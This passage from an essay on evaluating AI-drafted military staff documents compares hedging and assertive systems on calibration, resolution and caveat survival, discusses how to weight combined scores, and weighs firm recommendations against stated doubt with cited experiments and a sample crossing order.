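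| Omitted share | Lower | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Caveats surviving six updates | Higher | 70% | 98% |

A real table should give a margin of error for each figure and a column for the officers' documents.

The hedging system scores better on overconfidence, calibration, hardening and caveat survival. But a commander can't tell a sound plan from a bad one by reading its documents, so its resolution is zero. Measuring resolution requires readers and known outcomes, so a screening test should instead measure the share of firm reports that the system hedges without reason. To do this, the evaluator gives the system a confirmed report and checks whether the draft hedges it with "may".

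Hedging leads to worse decisions in the earlier example, where a failed crossing means a loss of 10 units and sending a second bridging company prevents the failure at a loss of 2. Sending the company is worthwhile when the chance of success is below 0.80. The assertive system's readers send it only for the weak plans and lose 1.5 on average, while the hedging system's readers send it every time and lose 2.

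The assertive system can also do harm. If sending the second company counts as a loss of 5 units, it is worth sending only when the chance of success is below 0.50. Readers who give a weak plan a 0.55 chance don't send the company, although the plan's real chance is 0.30. Both systems' readers then lose an average of 4 units, whereas readers with correct probabilities would lose 3. Overconfidence does damage when it moves a reader's estimate past the probability at which the decision changes, and that probability depends on the operation.

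The assertive system has the better Brier score here, but a system that hedges everything can sometimes score better. If the assertive system's readers gave the strong claims 1.00 and the weak ones 0.80, their Brier score would be 0.28, worse than the hedging system's 0.24, although their resolution would still be 0.09. Resolution matters because a commander can learn to discount a staff that is always too sure, but can't recover distinctions that are missing from the document. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 68% of the officials had worse Brier scores than they would have had by answering 50% to every question, so a system that gives its readers no information could beat many human forecasters on this score.

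### One score or several

A single score lets people who buy software rank the bids. It also makes it harder for a vendor to advertise only its favorable results, as it could with a table of eight rows. The choice of weights does not always matter. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that their weighted score and a plain count of correct items ranked twenty models in almost the same order.

Weights matter much more when the measures favour different systems. An evaluator who chooses the components of a combined score after seeing the figures can then choose which system wins. Suppose the score averages three figures based on the table: 1 minus the size of the readers' average error, the share of uncertain reports not hardened, and the share of caveats that survive. The hedging system scores 0.97 and the assertive system 0.78. If the average also includes the share of firm reports left firm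 and 1 minus the omitted share, the assertive system scores 0.84 and the hedging system 0.76.

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a similar problem with classifiers. A model that always predicts "no terrorist attack" would be right 99.99999% of the time but useless. The department adds that decision makers usually prefer one of two models with the same F1 score, because missed threats and false alarms have different consequences. It advises testers to ask the people who will use the system which error matters more.

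The better choice is a profile with one main measure and a few minimum standards, all fixed before the test. The Brier score of officers' answers is a good main measure because it rewards both calibration and resolution without anyone having to choose how to weight them. A system should also have to meet minimum standards for resolution, hardening and the omitted share. The report should describe any ruinous omission in words, since a single one can matter more to a commander than its weight in the score suggests. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report their counts of serious mistakes separately for a similar reason.

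### Firm recommendations and stated doubt

Many officers would object that a test like this rewards the wrong kind of staff work. A commander has to choose, often within minutes, and subordinate units can't start preparing until that happens. A staff that lists every doubt without saying which ones matter leaves the commander to do the staff's job. Hedges can also protect the author more than they inform the reader, because nobody can prove "may" wrong. Waiting for more certainty also gives the enemy time to move. If the enemy's tank reserve has a 5% chance of leaving its position in any hour, there is a 14% chance that it will leave during the three hours engineers need to check the far bank.

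Experimental evidence supports the worry that giving odds in numbers can encourage delay. Friedman and colleagues described a proposed hostage rescue to 199 officials at a second military college, giving the odds to some in words and to others in numbers. On a seven-point scale, support for the raid averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Numbers also made members of the public more cautious. In the main sample of 208 officials, who also judged a drone strike and aid to local forces, the overall drop in support for acting was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers accept that the extra caution is not always good, since "sometimes, the right move is to act, incomplete information and all."

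However, this experiment compared two ways of stating the same doubts, so it doesn't show that leaving doubts out leads to better decisions. The numbers may even have helped readers see a good reason to be cautious. In one version, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and "very likely" that soldiers could rescue them if they were. In numbers, that was 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of success. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from careful thought or from a dislike of numbers.

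Experiments with hedges support both sides. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges placed only on wrong moves did little to discourage people from correct ones, but hedges that followed the model's own uncertainty did discourage them. So the officers' complaint is justified when a staff hedges in the wrong places, as a language model may well do.

A recommendation identifies the best option, but a commander also needs to know how likely that option is to succeed. General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama in 2009 that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". As Friedman and colleagues point out, the best available chance may still not be worth taking, and McChrystal's report did not directly address whether this one was.

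A leader can give a firm order while openly unsure. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that some of the analysts involved put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan at between 40% and 60%, and that Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". He ordered the raid anyway. One success can't show that this is the best way to decide.

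A staff can do the same in a few lines:

> We recommend crossing at Site A. We estimate a 70% chance of securing the crossing by H+12. The main doubt is whether the far bank can bear tanks, which engineers can check by H−3. If the bank is too soft, we recommend Site B instead.

The recommendation is firm. The doubt is specific, comes with a way to resolve it, and adds perhaps fifteen seconds of reading. A staff that prefers words to percentages should choose the words carefully. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood probability terms better when researchers based the definitions on evidence of how readers use the terms than when the definitions came from the official American and British intelligence scales.

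An evaluator can test both positions by giving officers one of three versions of the same document: a firm recommendation with no doubts, a firm recommendation followed by the main doubt, or a recommendation hedged throughout. The officers decide under time pressure. The right decision is to act at once in half the scenarios and to wait for a check in the other half. If the stated doubt makes officers wait equally often in both halves, the critics are right that candour reduces initiative. If it makes them wait mainly when waiting is the right decision, the extra sentences are worth the commander's time.
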